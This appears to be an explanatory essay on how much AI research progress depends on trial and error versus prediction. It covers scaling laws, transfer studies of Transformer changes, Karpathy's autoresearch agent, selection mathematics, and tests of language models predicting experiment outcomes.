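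Commenters on the forum LessWrong replied to *superintelligence is not omniscience* that an intelligent agent can avoid what it cannot predict. Expert pinball players, for instance, keep the ball where they can control it. AI engineers similarly prefer recipes that train stably, and they restart a run from an earlier point if the loss suddenly jumps. These choices make the experiments they care about more predictable than a randomly chosen chaotic system would be. But the engineers may learn little about less stable recipes, some of which might be better.

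### Simulators and shared experience

Sourbut grants that a good simulator makes thinking harder to distinguish from experimenting. A researcher with a perfect simulation of a field could run every experiment inside it, which would look a lot like skipping the real ones. Kelly objects that people still have to test the simulation against reality, and those tests can go only as fast as the real processes. A research world model is a rough simulator of this kind, and Wang and colleagues gave theirs access to an archive of real runs. Whether such a model lets researchers skip experiments or only reuses the results of old ones depends on how far its predictions hold for changes unlike those in the archive.

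AIs may also be able to gain experience much faster than people. A researcher who runs two experiments a week for thirty years sees about 3,000 results. A typical experiment by Wang and colleagues takes 42.3 GPU-hours. At that rate, 3,000 experiments would take about 127,000 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 10,000 chips could finish in 13 hours. Every copy of an AI could then draw on all the results, whereas people pass on their experience slowly and incompletely. An AI could also start from a laboratory's old logs and interviews with its staff, although experts never write down much of what they know.

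Sourbut lists most of these advantages himself. He also notes that AI trained with the basic methods appears to learn far less from each example than people do, though this may be changing as models grow. Sharing results between copies doesn't produce new results. An AI might see a career's worth of small experiments in a day and still have very few experiments at the scale of a commercial model to learn from.

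Neither side disputes that smarter researchers need fewer trials, or that even a superintelligence would have to wait for some results. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Sourbut about how many trials intelligence could save and whether an AI would need a steady supply of new data to keep its advantage. Researchers could test the need for new data by withholding a year of results from an AI and checking whether its predictions about the latest ideas got worse.

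## How much past AI progress came from trial and error

AI researchers found several of their best-known improvements without being able to explain why they worked, which suggests they were searching fairly blindly. Yet they have also predicted the results of very expensive training runs from cheap ones. How much this record supports Sourbut, or Yudkowsky and Soares, depends on whether anyone could have predicted the results that researchers failed to predict.

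### Gated layers and "divine benevolence"

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A Transformer alternates between attention layers, in which each token draws information from other tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A standard feed-forward layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁, replaces every negative number in the result with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂:

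output = max(0, xW₁)W₂.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried gated layers instead. A gated layer multiplies the input by two matrices, W and V, and uses the first result to control how much of the second passes through:

output = (f(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂,

where f is a simple function and ⊗ means multiplying matching entries. The third matrix would have made the model larger, so Shazeer cut the layer's width from 3,072 to 2,048. Three matrices of the smaller width have as many parameters as two of the larger.

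Shazeer trained seven alternatives to the standard layer, which had a loss of 1.677. The five gated versions all did better, with losses from 1.633 to 1.663. The other two, which only replaced the zeroing step with a smoother function, did slightly worse. He offered no explanation and attributed the success of gated layers to "divine benevolence". *GLU Variants* has become a popular example of AI's lack of theory. Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) said the reasons for this success were still poorly understood and proposed an explanation.

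But Shazeer did not choose gated layers at random. Other researchers had introduced them in 2016 for a different sort of network, and he adapted them to the Transformer. Someone who had seen the first two gated versions succeed would also have expected the next three to succeed. When a change resembles earlier successes, people can often predict that it will help, even if they can't explain why the earlier changes worked.

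### The alchemy dispute

Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht won an award for an older paper at NIPS 2017, a major machine learning conference. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy", full of tricks that worked well but that researchers barely understood (Windows on Theory, *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, 2018). François Chollet of Google later complained that people in the field relied on "folklore and magic spells" (quoted in Willison, 2018).

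Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that inventions have almost always come before the theories that explain them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He added that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it becomes important in practice. In his view, a preference for methods with mathematical guarantees had led researchers to neglect neural networks for over ten years.

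LeCun did not dispute that practice was ahead of theory. His steam engine also shows how theory can later replace trials. Sadi Carnot worked out that no heat engine can turn more than a fraction

1 − T_cold/T_hot

of its heat into work, with temperatures in kelvin. An engineer who reads that a new engine converts 40% of its heat while running between 400 and 300 kelvin can reject the claim without building anything, because the limit is 25%. AI researchers have few results of this kind, but James Watt didn't have Carnot's either.

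*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* suggests another reason why theory has lagged. AI researchers can directly optimize a system for the score they use to judge it, while practical and ethical constraints prevent medical researchers from doing this. Researchers who can easily run trials need theory less. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar point about software engineers and probe builders. The shortage of theory in AI is therefore only weak evidence that good theory is impossible.

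Rahimi and several colleagues proposed some remedies in 2018. One, according to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, was to remove the parts of a new algorithm one at a time and check whether it still worked. This requires more experiments at first, but researchers learn which part produced the gain, which makes later results easier to predict.

### Batch normalization and its mistaken explanation

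Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalization in 2015 with a clear argument for why it should help. As a network's early layers learn, the numbers they pass to later layers drift, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. Ioffe and Szegedy called this drift internal covariate shift. Their method rescales the numbers entering a layer to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across each batch of training examples. It made training faster and more stable, and most researchers accepted their explanation.

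In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested that explanation by reintroducing the drift. They trained image classifiers with batch normalization but added random noise after each normalized layer, changing the noise's average and spread at every step. This made the inputs to later layers drift more than in a network without batch normalization. The noisy networks still trained almost as well as those with undisturbed batch normalization, and much better than those without it. The same noise stopped a network without batch normalization from training at all.

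Santurkar and colleagues concluded that batch normalization works by making the loss change more smoothly as the parameters change. A correction to the parameters then stays accurate over a longer step, so researchers can use a higher learning rate. The team also tried three other ways of rescaling that do not control internal covariate shift, and these worked about as well. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) also explains the method's success without internal covariate shift, and criticizes the inventors' definition of the term as too vague to be proved wrong.

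Ioffe and Szegedy thus predicted the right result, but probably for the wrong reason. They also had a good precedent, because researchers had known since the 1990s that rescaling a network's input data helps. For AI forecasts too, a convincing explanation is poor evidence that a forecast is right, and a record of correct forecasts is better evidence.

### Most published changes do not carry over

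Individual successes reveal little about how often researchers guess right. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) re-tested many published changes under the same conditions, comparing them with a Transformer with 223 million parameters. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens, kept either the parameter count or computation roughly constant where they could, and left all other settings fixed with few exceptions. They also tested the finished models on language tasks and trained separate versions to translate English into German.

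Of the 51 variants in their results, 15 (29%) finished with a lower loss than the reference. Five of these were gated layers. Two others beat the reference by less than 0.01, which may be noise. The count is a little unfair to the inventors, because they designed some of the changes to save memory, such as sharing parameters between layers.

Most of the successful changes were small, made the model larger or slower, or came from people who had worked in the codebase (the shared program code) used for the tests. Narang and colleagues suspect that many changes depend on details of the code their inventors used. Another possibility is that the people who built the test codebase had better research taste, which would help in any laboratory, unlike a fit to one codebase.

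Narang and colleagues also considered whether they had made mistakes. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check their code, and all six who replied said it was correct. Poor settings could also have made a technique fail, so they tried 25 configurations of one unsuccessful design, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than their first attempt. The best reduced the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, which was still worse than the reference model's 2.182 at the same point in training.

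The inventor of a change had usually run an experiment and seen a gain, but such a result only roughly predicts what the change will do in another laboratory's model. An AI that could predict which gains carry over to other models would be useful both before and after the first experiment.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 newer changes to a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They judged each model by its average accuracy on 12 tests of knowledge and reading. The baseline model's score varied between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. If none of the 19 changes had any effect, about one would still be expected to look significant at the usual 5% level by luck, so they also used a stricter threshold of about 0.26%, which is 5% divided by 19. Six changes improved accuracy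 significantly at the 5% level, and two of those also met the stricter threshold, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points.

They then tried 12 of the changes at 3 billion parameters. Three of them, including one of the two winners, failed to train in all three attempts. The other nine helped or hurt as they had at the smaller size, but the helpful ones ranked in a different order. Zhao and colleagues did not tune the settings for each change, so better settings might have let some of the failed ones train. Their smaller runs were a better guide to whether a change would help than to which change would help most.

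### Predicting large runs from small ones

Researchers have been far more successful at predicting what happens when they enlarge a model without changing its design. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, showed that a language model's loss falls along smooth curves as parameters, data or computing power increase. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic formula as

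L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, and A and α are numbers that researchers fit to their results.

Suppose that the floor is 1.9, and that two small runs using 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations finish with losses of 4.00 and 3.595. The part of the loss above the floor has fallen from 2.10 to 1.695, a factor of 0.807, which corresponds to α = 0.093. If the pattern holds, every further tenfold increase in computation multiplies this part by 0.807 again. A run with 10²² operations should therefore finish at

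1.9 + 2.10 × 0.807⁴ ≈ 2.79.

The two small runs together use about a thousandth of the computation of the large one. The losses are invented, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this value of α and used this floor for its small models. Laboratories use many more than two runs, and usually have to estimate the floor too.

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind when it predicted GPT-4's final loss. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI fitted a formula to smaller models trained by the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the actual loss was very close to the prediction.

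Scaling laws also help researchers decide how to spend a fixed amount of computation. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here E is the floor, the second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. Training takes about C = 6ND operations, so with a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on less text. We substitute D = C/(6N) and find the N that minimizes the loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through this derivation. If α and β are equal, as they nearly are in practice, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is about 20 at every budget.

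For a budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, which DeepMind had spent on an earlier model called Gopher, this rule gives

N = √(C/120) ≈ 69 billion parameters and D = 20N ≈ 1.4 trillion tokens.

DeepMind trained a model of about this shape, called Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Gopher and OpenAI's GPT-3 were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, so both were much too large for their training data. A lab that knew the rule could avoid training a series of large models to find the right size.

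Greg Yang and colleagues found a similar shortcut for settings such as the learning rate in their 2022 work on hyperparameter transfer. The best learning rate ordinarily changes as layers get wider, so one that works in a small model may be wrong for a large one. Yang's team used the mathematics of very wide networks to work out how to adjust the starting parameters and learning rates so that training changes each layer's output by a similar amount at any width. With a common training method, this means dividing the inner layers' learning rate by the increase in width. If 0.004 works best at a width of 256, then 0.00025 should work at 4,096, which is 16 times wider.

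Yang and colleagues tuned a model with 40 million parameters, then used adjusted versions of its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much computation as training the larger model. The method doesn't work for every setting. For instance, settings that prevent a model from memorising its training data generally need separate tuning.

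### Where these forecasts fail

A scaling law is accurate only if it is fitted to the right small runs. Kaplan and colleagues' formula implied that someone with ten times the computing power should train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to more than 400 models and found that model size and the amount of text should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to using small models, leaving some parameters out of the count, and keeping the warm-up period the same length in short and long runs.

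Even Hoffmann's formula is less certain than the example suggests. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) points out that one version put the best model size for Gopher's computing budget at 40 billion parameters, while another of Hoffmann's methods, applied to a different collection of text, gave 73 billion. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in scale between the small runs and the large one grew.

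A wrong estimate of the floor also shifts the forecast. If the floor in the invented example were 2.1, the same two small runs would give a forecast of 2.83 for the large run instead of 2.79. That difference of 0.04 is close to the gain from Shazeer's best gated layer.

It is also hard to predict particular skills from a forecast of the loss. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems fairly well, but it reported that other abilities remained hard to predict. One task was to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Predicting skill from loss can be even harder when the design changes. One change that Zhao and colleagues tried raised the loss by only 2.4% but cut test accuracy by 16 percentage points.

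Short runs can also mislead a laboratory into rejecting a change that would help or keeping one that wouldn't. One of Narang and colleagues' variants, the mixture of softmaxes, was clearly behind the reference after an eighth of the training (2.227 against 2.182) but finished ahead. Shazeer saw the reverse with a smoother function called GELU, which was 0.014 better early in training but no better by the end.

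Long-term progress depends most on whether an idea keeps its advantage in larger models. Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute-equivalent gain of new methods, which is how many times more computation the old method needs to match the new one. An earlier estimate put the total gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000 times. But when Gundlach and colleagues removed modern improvements from a small Transformer, they found that most gave a gain of less than two times. The combined gain over an LSTM, the architecture that Transformers replaced, was only 7.9 times. This is less than the 21.7 times they would have got by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements partly overlap.

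They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. At an easy loss target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation, and at a harder one 29 times. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the budget of a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated an advantage of 352 times for the move to Transformers, 3.7 times for Hoffmann's better balance of model size and data, and 2.6 times for everything else:

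352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The researchers' own models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. They also did not test improvements in training data, and their total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, two ideas contributed more than all the small improvements combined, and tests at a single small size would have greatly understated their value. They add that some ideas may hurt small models but help large ones. Suppose a change makes training half as efficient at 10¹⁸ operations. Few researchers would keep working on it after that test. But if its relative efficiency triples with each hundredfold increase in computation, it would be 1.5 times as efficient as the old method at 10²⁰ operations and 13.5 times at 10²⁴.

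### Search by mass trial

AI agents now make it practical to test hundreds of small changes with little thought about each. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a system that does this. According to VentureBeat, an agent reads the training program, proposes a change, edits the code and trains a small model, typically for five minutes. It keeps the change if the loss falls and otherwise restores the old code. In one overnight session it ran 126 experiments and reduced the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte.

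Karpathy then left an agent running for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 improvements, which he reported also worked in larger models. Together, the improvements cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Kahn (2026) described the experiment in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* as a glimpse of where AI research is heading. The blog Garry's List mentions another of Karpathy's runs, which found 29 improvements in 276 experiments. Willison (2026) reports that Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used a version of the approach outside AI training, making one of the company's programs for generating web pages 53% faster at its main task.

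The published success rates vary widely, partly because researchers count success differently:

| Experiments | Tried | Successful | Rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 300 | 114 | 38% | Any positive gain |
| Narang and colleagues | 51 | 15 | 29% | Lower final loss |
| Zhao and colleagues | 19 | 2 | 11% | Higher accuracy by a strict statistical test |
| Karpathy, 276 experiments | 276 | 29 | 11% | Agent kept the change |
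| Karpathy, two-day run | about 700 | about 20 | 3% | Improvements that also helped larger models |

The 3% success rate of Karpathy's agent doesn't mean that it searched blindly. The agent used a language model trained on a great deal of text about how to train models, and it was trying to improve a program that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. Nobody seems to have published a success rate for random changes to the same program for comparison.

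The method also depends on cheap trials. Running 700 five-minute trials on one chip takes about 58 hours. Lin and colleagues estimated that a trial of their 486-million-parameter model cost roughly $640, so 700 of those would cost almost $450,000. Mass trial is therefore best suited to small, quick improvements. The move to Transformers, by contrast, showed its full value only at scales where few laboratories could afford hundreds of trials.

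Some improvements come from intuition or luck rather than a planned search. Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, writes in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that researchers rely heavily on looking through data, building intuitions and launching large runs on a hunch. His team found that a small set of artificial examples for teaching a model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning, which he calls "a lucky find". An agent that measured only instruction following would have missed those other gains.

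### Unpredicted or unpredictable?

An unpredicted result is unpredictable only if nobody could have forecast it from the information available at the time, using less computation than the experiment did. Most of the evidence for blind search shows that results were unpredicted, but not that they were unpredictable.

Random variation between runs explains little of the difference in how well ideas performed. Narang and colleagues trained each variant five times for an eighth of the full length. For most variants the standard deviation of the loss was below 0.02, while average losses ranged from 2.13 to 2.91 across variants. An idea that did badly once would nearly always do badly again. So a forecaster had something to learn, although even a repeatable result can take a full run to discover.

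In both re-tests, the bad ideas were easier to tell apart than the good ones. Zhao and colleagues' worst change lowered accuracy by 16 points, while their six apparent improvements each raised it by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2 points. A forecaster could plausibly learn to spot the worst ideas, but ranking the best few would be much harder, because even repeating the experiment might put them in a different order.

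Kaplan's error was probably avoidable. Two of its causes, leaving some parameters out of the count and using a fixed warm-up, were flaws in method that a more careful researcher could have noticed in 2020. The growing advantage of Transformers may have been predictable too, since Gundlach and colleagues saw it in models tiny by modern standards by comparing several sizes instead of one. In both cases, better thinking would have led to better small experiments, though it might not have made experiments unnecessary.

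Hindsight makes such cases look easier than they were. Gundlach and colleagues knew which architecture had won, so they knew which comparison to make. A researcher in 2017 would have had to measure many candidates, each at several sizes. Batch normalization also shows how readily experts accept a plausible explanation of a result they already know. A fair test would ask for forecasts before the results exist, or at least hide the results from the forecaster, as researchers now do when they measure how well AI models predict experiments.

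Researchers found most of the regularities that now replace trials by running trials. The main exception is Yang and colleagues' rule for learning rates, which they derived mathematically before checking it on real models. Nobody has derived Hoffmann's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter this way. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) notes that the formula behind the ratio lacks theoretical support and sometimes conflicts with theory in simple models. It also reports that loss follows power laws even when a small Transformer is trained on random walks through a random network. Those data contain no power laws, so the structure of human language can't be the whole explanation. A better theorist might explain these curves and need far fewer than 400 models to fit them, but for now researchers have to measure the exponents α and β.

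## What a better prediction is worth

If a laboratory has 100 ideas and enough computing time to test only one, a predictor that ranks the ideas better than chance will help it choose. A short calculation shows how much it helps.

### Choosing one idea out of many

Suppose that the gains of N ideas follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and that the predictions also follow a bell curve and have a correlation r with the gains. Each idea's gain is then

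gain = μ + σ × (r × S + √(1 − r²) × e).

Here S is the prediction for that idea, on a scale where predictions average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The term e covers everything the predictor misses. It is a random number on the same scale, unrelated to S. If the laboratory picks the idea with the highest S, e will be zero on average, as it is for any other idea, so

expected gain of the top pick = μ + r × σ × E[max of N],

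where E[max of N] is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard bell curve.

There is no simple formula for E[max of N], as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern notes, but a computer can work it out from an integral that Cook (2022) gives in *Order statistics for normal distributions*:

E[max of N] = N × ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the share of the curve below x. The result is about 1.77 for 16 ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. As in Sourbut's example of picking the best of many proposals, it grows slowly. The largest of N draws is roughly a one-in-N value, as tsvibt (2022) explains in *The power of selection*, and on a bell curve even a one-in-1,000 value is only 3.1 standard deviations above the average.

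*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model and reports a correlation of about 0.7 for the best of five language models on small machine-learning problems. At that correlation, the top pick from 100 ideas is on average 0.7 × 2.51 ≈ 1.76σ better than the average idea. A laboratory that chose ideas at random would have to test about 16 and keep the best one to do as well. A perfect predictor's top pick would be on average 2.51σ better than the average idea, which the laboratory could match without a predictor only by testing all 100.

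| Correlation r | Top pick of 100, above the average idea | Random runs needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75σ | 2 to 3 |
| 0.5 | 1.25σ | about 6 |
| 0.7 | 1.76σ | about 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.26σ | about 50 |
| 1.0 | 2.51σ | 100 |

### Why the same improvement looks small or large

Improving the correlation from 0.7 to 1 multiplies the expected gain by 1.4, but one chosen run then replaces six times as many random runs. The two figures differ because random search has steeply diminishing returns. The first 16 random runs find an idea 1.77σ above average, and the other 84 add only 0.74σ. With 1,000 ideas, the gain still rises by a factor of 1.4, but the number of random runs replaced rises from about 50 to 1,000.

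So the same perfect predictor could make experiments a hundred times more productive, measured by the number of runs, and improve on today's best model by 40%, measured by the gain. The number of runs matters to a laboratory that would otherwise test everything, while the gain matters to one that can do only one run, however good or bad its predictions are.

The factor of 1.4 also applies only to the top pick's distance from the average idea. If the average idea does harm, better prediction increases the top pick's improvement over the reference by a larger factor. For example, if μ = −1σ, only about 16% of ideas help. The top pick then improves on the reference by 0.76σ when r = 0.7 and by 1.51σ, about twice as much, when r = 1.

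A few trials can make up for most of a predictor's weakness. If the laboratory tests the ten highest-ranked of its 100 ideas and keeps the best, it can expect a result about 2.4σ above average with r = 0.7, close to the 2.51σ of a perfect predictor. Testing ten random ideas would give only 1.54σ. An imperfect AI predictor could therefore eliminate 90% of the trials with little loss, but the last ten would be much harder to eliminate.

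### Noise and misleading tests

Random variation between runs limits how high r can go. If the true effects of the ideas have a standard deviation t and the noise in a single run has a standard deviation n, the highest possible correlation between predictions and measured gains is

r_max = t / √(t² + n²).

When the two are equal, the limit is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Averaging four runs of each idea halves the noise and raises the limit to 0.89. Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once and do not know the limit for their data, so their best model's 0.7 could be mediocre if the runs were precise, or close to the best possible if they were very noisy.

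The limit can vary a great deal between models. Lin and colleagues put the noise at 0.0008 for one model and 0.0056 for another. If true effects had a standard deviation of 0.003, the limit would be 0.97 for the first model and 0.47 for the second.

Noise also makes experiments less useful. When noise and true effects are equally large, the result of a single run correlates only 0.71 with the true effect. A laboratory that tests all 100 ideas once and keeps the one with the best score will then get an idea that is, on average, 1.77t above the mean, compared with 2.51t if there were no noise. A predictor with the same 0.71 correlation would do just as well without running anything. Prediction can therefore replace a single noisy run more easily than a precise one.

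Repeating a test reduces noise, but it doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016), a study of drug discovery, distinguishes a test's reliability from its predictive validity. A test is reliable if it gives the same answer each time. It has high predictive validity if it ranks candidates in the same order as the outcome that finally matters. For example, a drug might cure mice every time the test is repeated and still fail in people.

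Scannell and Bosley calculate that when successes are rare, a change of 0.1 in a test's correlation with the final outcome can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates it can process. The selection formula gives a similar result. With r = 0.5 and 1,000 ideas, the top pick is 1.62σ above average. With r = 0.4, a laboratory would need more than 20,000 ideas to get an equally good top pick.

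They suggest that this explains why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists became able to make and test compounds far faster. In their view, the best disease models led to good treatments, which left researchers working on diseases whose models predict poorly. This is a hypothesis, because they have no direct measurements of the decline. AI researchers could run into the same problem if they use up the ideas that help in small runs and have to look for ideas that help only large models.

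### Rare large successes

Correlation can be a poor measure of a predictor's value when one idea is far better than the rest. Suppose that 99 of 100 ideas have gains that follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other idea has a gain of 10. One predictor gives the correct gain for the best idea but predicts 0 for all the others. A second predictor gives the correct gains for the other 99 but predicts 0 for the best idea. Both sets of predictions have a correlation of 0.71 with the actual gains, but the first predictor's top pick has a gain of 10 and the second's has a gain of about 2.5.

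If AI progress depends on a few large advances, as Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the Transformer suggests, a predictor that spotted one early could be extremely valuable even if it was mediocre at ranking small changes. A predictor trained and tested on ordinary changes to a training recipe could miss the next large advance even if its predictions correlated strongly with the results.

### Better ideas to choose from

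In the selection formula, any increase in the average gain μ adds fully to the result, while better ranking increases only the second term. A proposer with better ideas can therefore help more than a better predictor. When Bansal and colleagues asked models for changes that would improve a score, 88% of the ideas from Claude Fable 5.1 did so, compared with 62% from GPT-6 Astra and 52% from the open-weight model Kimi K3. If gains followed a bell curve with the same spread σ for each proposer, Fable's average idea would be 1.17σ better than no change, and Kimi's only 0.05σ better. A laboratory using a predictor with r = 0.7 would then have to pick the top-ranked of about a dozen Kimi ideas to match, on average, one Fable idea chosen at random. This comparison is rough, because a proposer can have a high success rate with safe ideas that each help very little.

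Scannell and Bosley's equations show the value of a good starting pool when candidates pass through several tests. They take the ratio of good to bad candidates at the start and multiply it at each stage by

(share of good candidates that pass) / (share of bad candidates that pass).

Suppose there is one good idea for every 1,000 bad ones, and a test passes 80% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad. Each such test multiplies the ratio of good ideas to bad by 8, so after three tests the ratio is 512 to 1,000, and about one in three surviving ideas is good. Doubling the initial ratio would double the final one, and so would improving any one test so that it multiplies the ratio by 16 instead of 8.

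### Better predictions can mean more tests

Economists have studied a similar problem in drug and materials research. In *Superhuman Science* (2022), a Brookings working paper, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl model discovery as prediction followed by testing. An innovator has N possible combinations, of which G would succeed, and uses data on past successes and failures to rank them. The chance of success for the combination ranked k is

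p(k) = 1 / (1 + K × exp(β × (k − G − 1))), with K = (N − G)/G.

β measures how well the predictor discriminates. If β is 0, every combination has the same chance of success, G/N. As β grows, the chances approach 1 for the first G combinations and 0 for the rest. A success is worth 1, each test costs c, and every combination must be tested before it reaches the market.

Their main result is that better prediction raises the expected value of innovation but can either increase or decrease the number of tests. For example, with N = 1,000, G = 10 and c = 0.1, increasing β from 0.5 to 1 raises the best-ranked combination's chance of success from 60% to over 99%.

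If every success is valuable in its own right, the innovator should test every combination with at least a 10% chance of success. Better prediction raises the number of combinations worth testing from 6 to 8, and the expected value after costs from 1.4 to 5.0.

If the innovator needs only one success and has to choose all the tests in advance, a second test is useful only when the first fails. With the weaker predictor, the first test fails often enough to justify running two, whereas one is enough with the better predictor, which raises the expected value from 0.59 to 0.90. But if each test cost 0.7, the innovator would run none with the weaker predictor and one with the better.

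AI research has features of both situations. Researchers can combine many improvements in one recipe, so a second success is still useful, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the improvements partly overlap. A laboratory with better predictions might therefore still use all its experiment compute and make more progress with it. The number of experiments it runs would be a poor sign of how good its predictions are.

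When successes are independent, higher test costs also reduce the benefit of better prediction. If each test in the example cost 0.5 instead of 0.1, the same improvement in β would add about 2.2 to the expected value instead of 3.6. In a follow-up paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2023), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl conclude that innovators may miss much of the benefit of AI unless they also invest in testing capacity.

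Better prediction may also favour riskier ideas when the innovator runs tests one at a time and stops at the first success. Agrawal and colleagues use a rule by the economist Martin Weitzman, which ranks each option by

payoff − cost of a test / chance of success.

Suppose each test costs 1, and an idea's score is its payoff minus (test cost ÷ chance of success). A safe idea with a 50% chance of paying 10 and a long shot with a 10% chance of paying 18 both score 8. If a better predictor raises the chances to 60% and 12%, the safe idea scores 8.3 and the long shot 9.7. The innovator should then try the long shot first, even though its chance rose by only 2 percentage points, because a failure costs only one test and leaves the safe idea available.

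The Brookings model is theoretical, and Agrawal and colleagues chose its ranking formula for convenience. They also assume that an idea either succeeds or fails and that a final test is always necessary. In a version with a screening stage before the final test, the innovator can skip the screen when the predicted chance of success is high enough. In AI research, this would mean starting a large training run without first trying the change on a small model.

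### What a failed trial is worth

The selection formula covers a single choice and gives a failed trial no value, but a failure can improve later predictions. Suppose a laboratory has a predictor with r = 0.5 and will choose from 100 new ideas in each of the next ten rounds. Testing the top-ranked idea now gives an expected 1.25σ. If testing a less promising idea would raise r to 0.6, each later round would gain 0.1 × 2.51 ≈ 0.25σ, or 2.5σ in total. The laboratory would then gain more by running the less promising test.

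Agrawal and colleagues describe a trade-off between exploiting a predictor and improving it. Predictors are most accurate for the kinds of ideas researchers have often tried, so a lab that always tests the top-ranked idea will tend to keep testing those kinds. One remedy is to run some tests where the predictor is least confident. These tests fail more often, and their results help competitors if the lab publishes them, so Agrawal and colleagues expect private companies to run too few.

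Researchers have much stronger incentives to publish successes than failures, but a predictor needs examples of both to learn to tell them apart. A company that keeps complete records of its failed runs therefore has training data that its competitors cannot find in published papers.

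## How well AI models predict the results of machine-learning experiments

Since June 2025, four groups have tested language models by hiding the results of experiments and asking the models to predict them. Two used ideas from published papers, and the other two used data-science problems small enough that they could run every candidate.

### Choosing between two research ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built a test in which each question describes a research goal, such as jailbreaking a language model (getting it to break its own safety rules), and two methods of reaching it. The forecaster predicts which method did better on more of the benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in the original paper. Both methods come from the same paper because different papers often use different data or settings. Students checked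 1,585 test questions against the papers. At least one method in each pair came out after the tested models' training data ended.

Language models often favour an option because of its position, so Wen and colleagues asked each question twice, with the methods in opposite orders. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the winner both times. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a tool that found and summarised earlier papers. The reasoning models o1 and o3 scored about the same or slightly better.

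Wen and colleagues call this random guessing, but chance is hard to define under their rule. A model that guessed separately at each reading would pass 25% of the questions, and one that repeated its first guess would pass 50%. If GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on a quarter of the questions, for example, it was right on 69% (52/75) of the others. The rule may therefore have hidden some ability, though a model whose answers depend on the order of the options isn't much use to a laboratory.

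The team then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs labelled with the winner, which raised its score to 77%. When they trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored only 48%, perhaps because the model had generated the reasoning used for training itself, when its accuracy was still close to chance.

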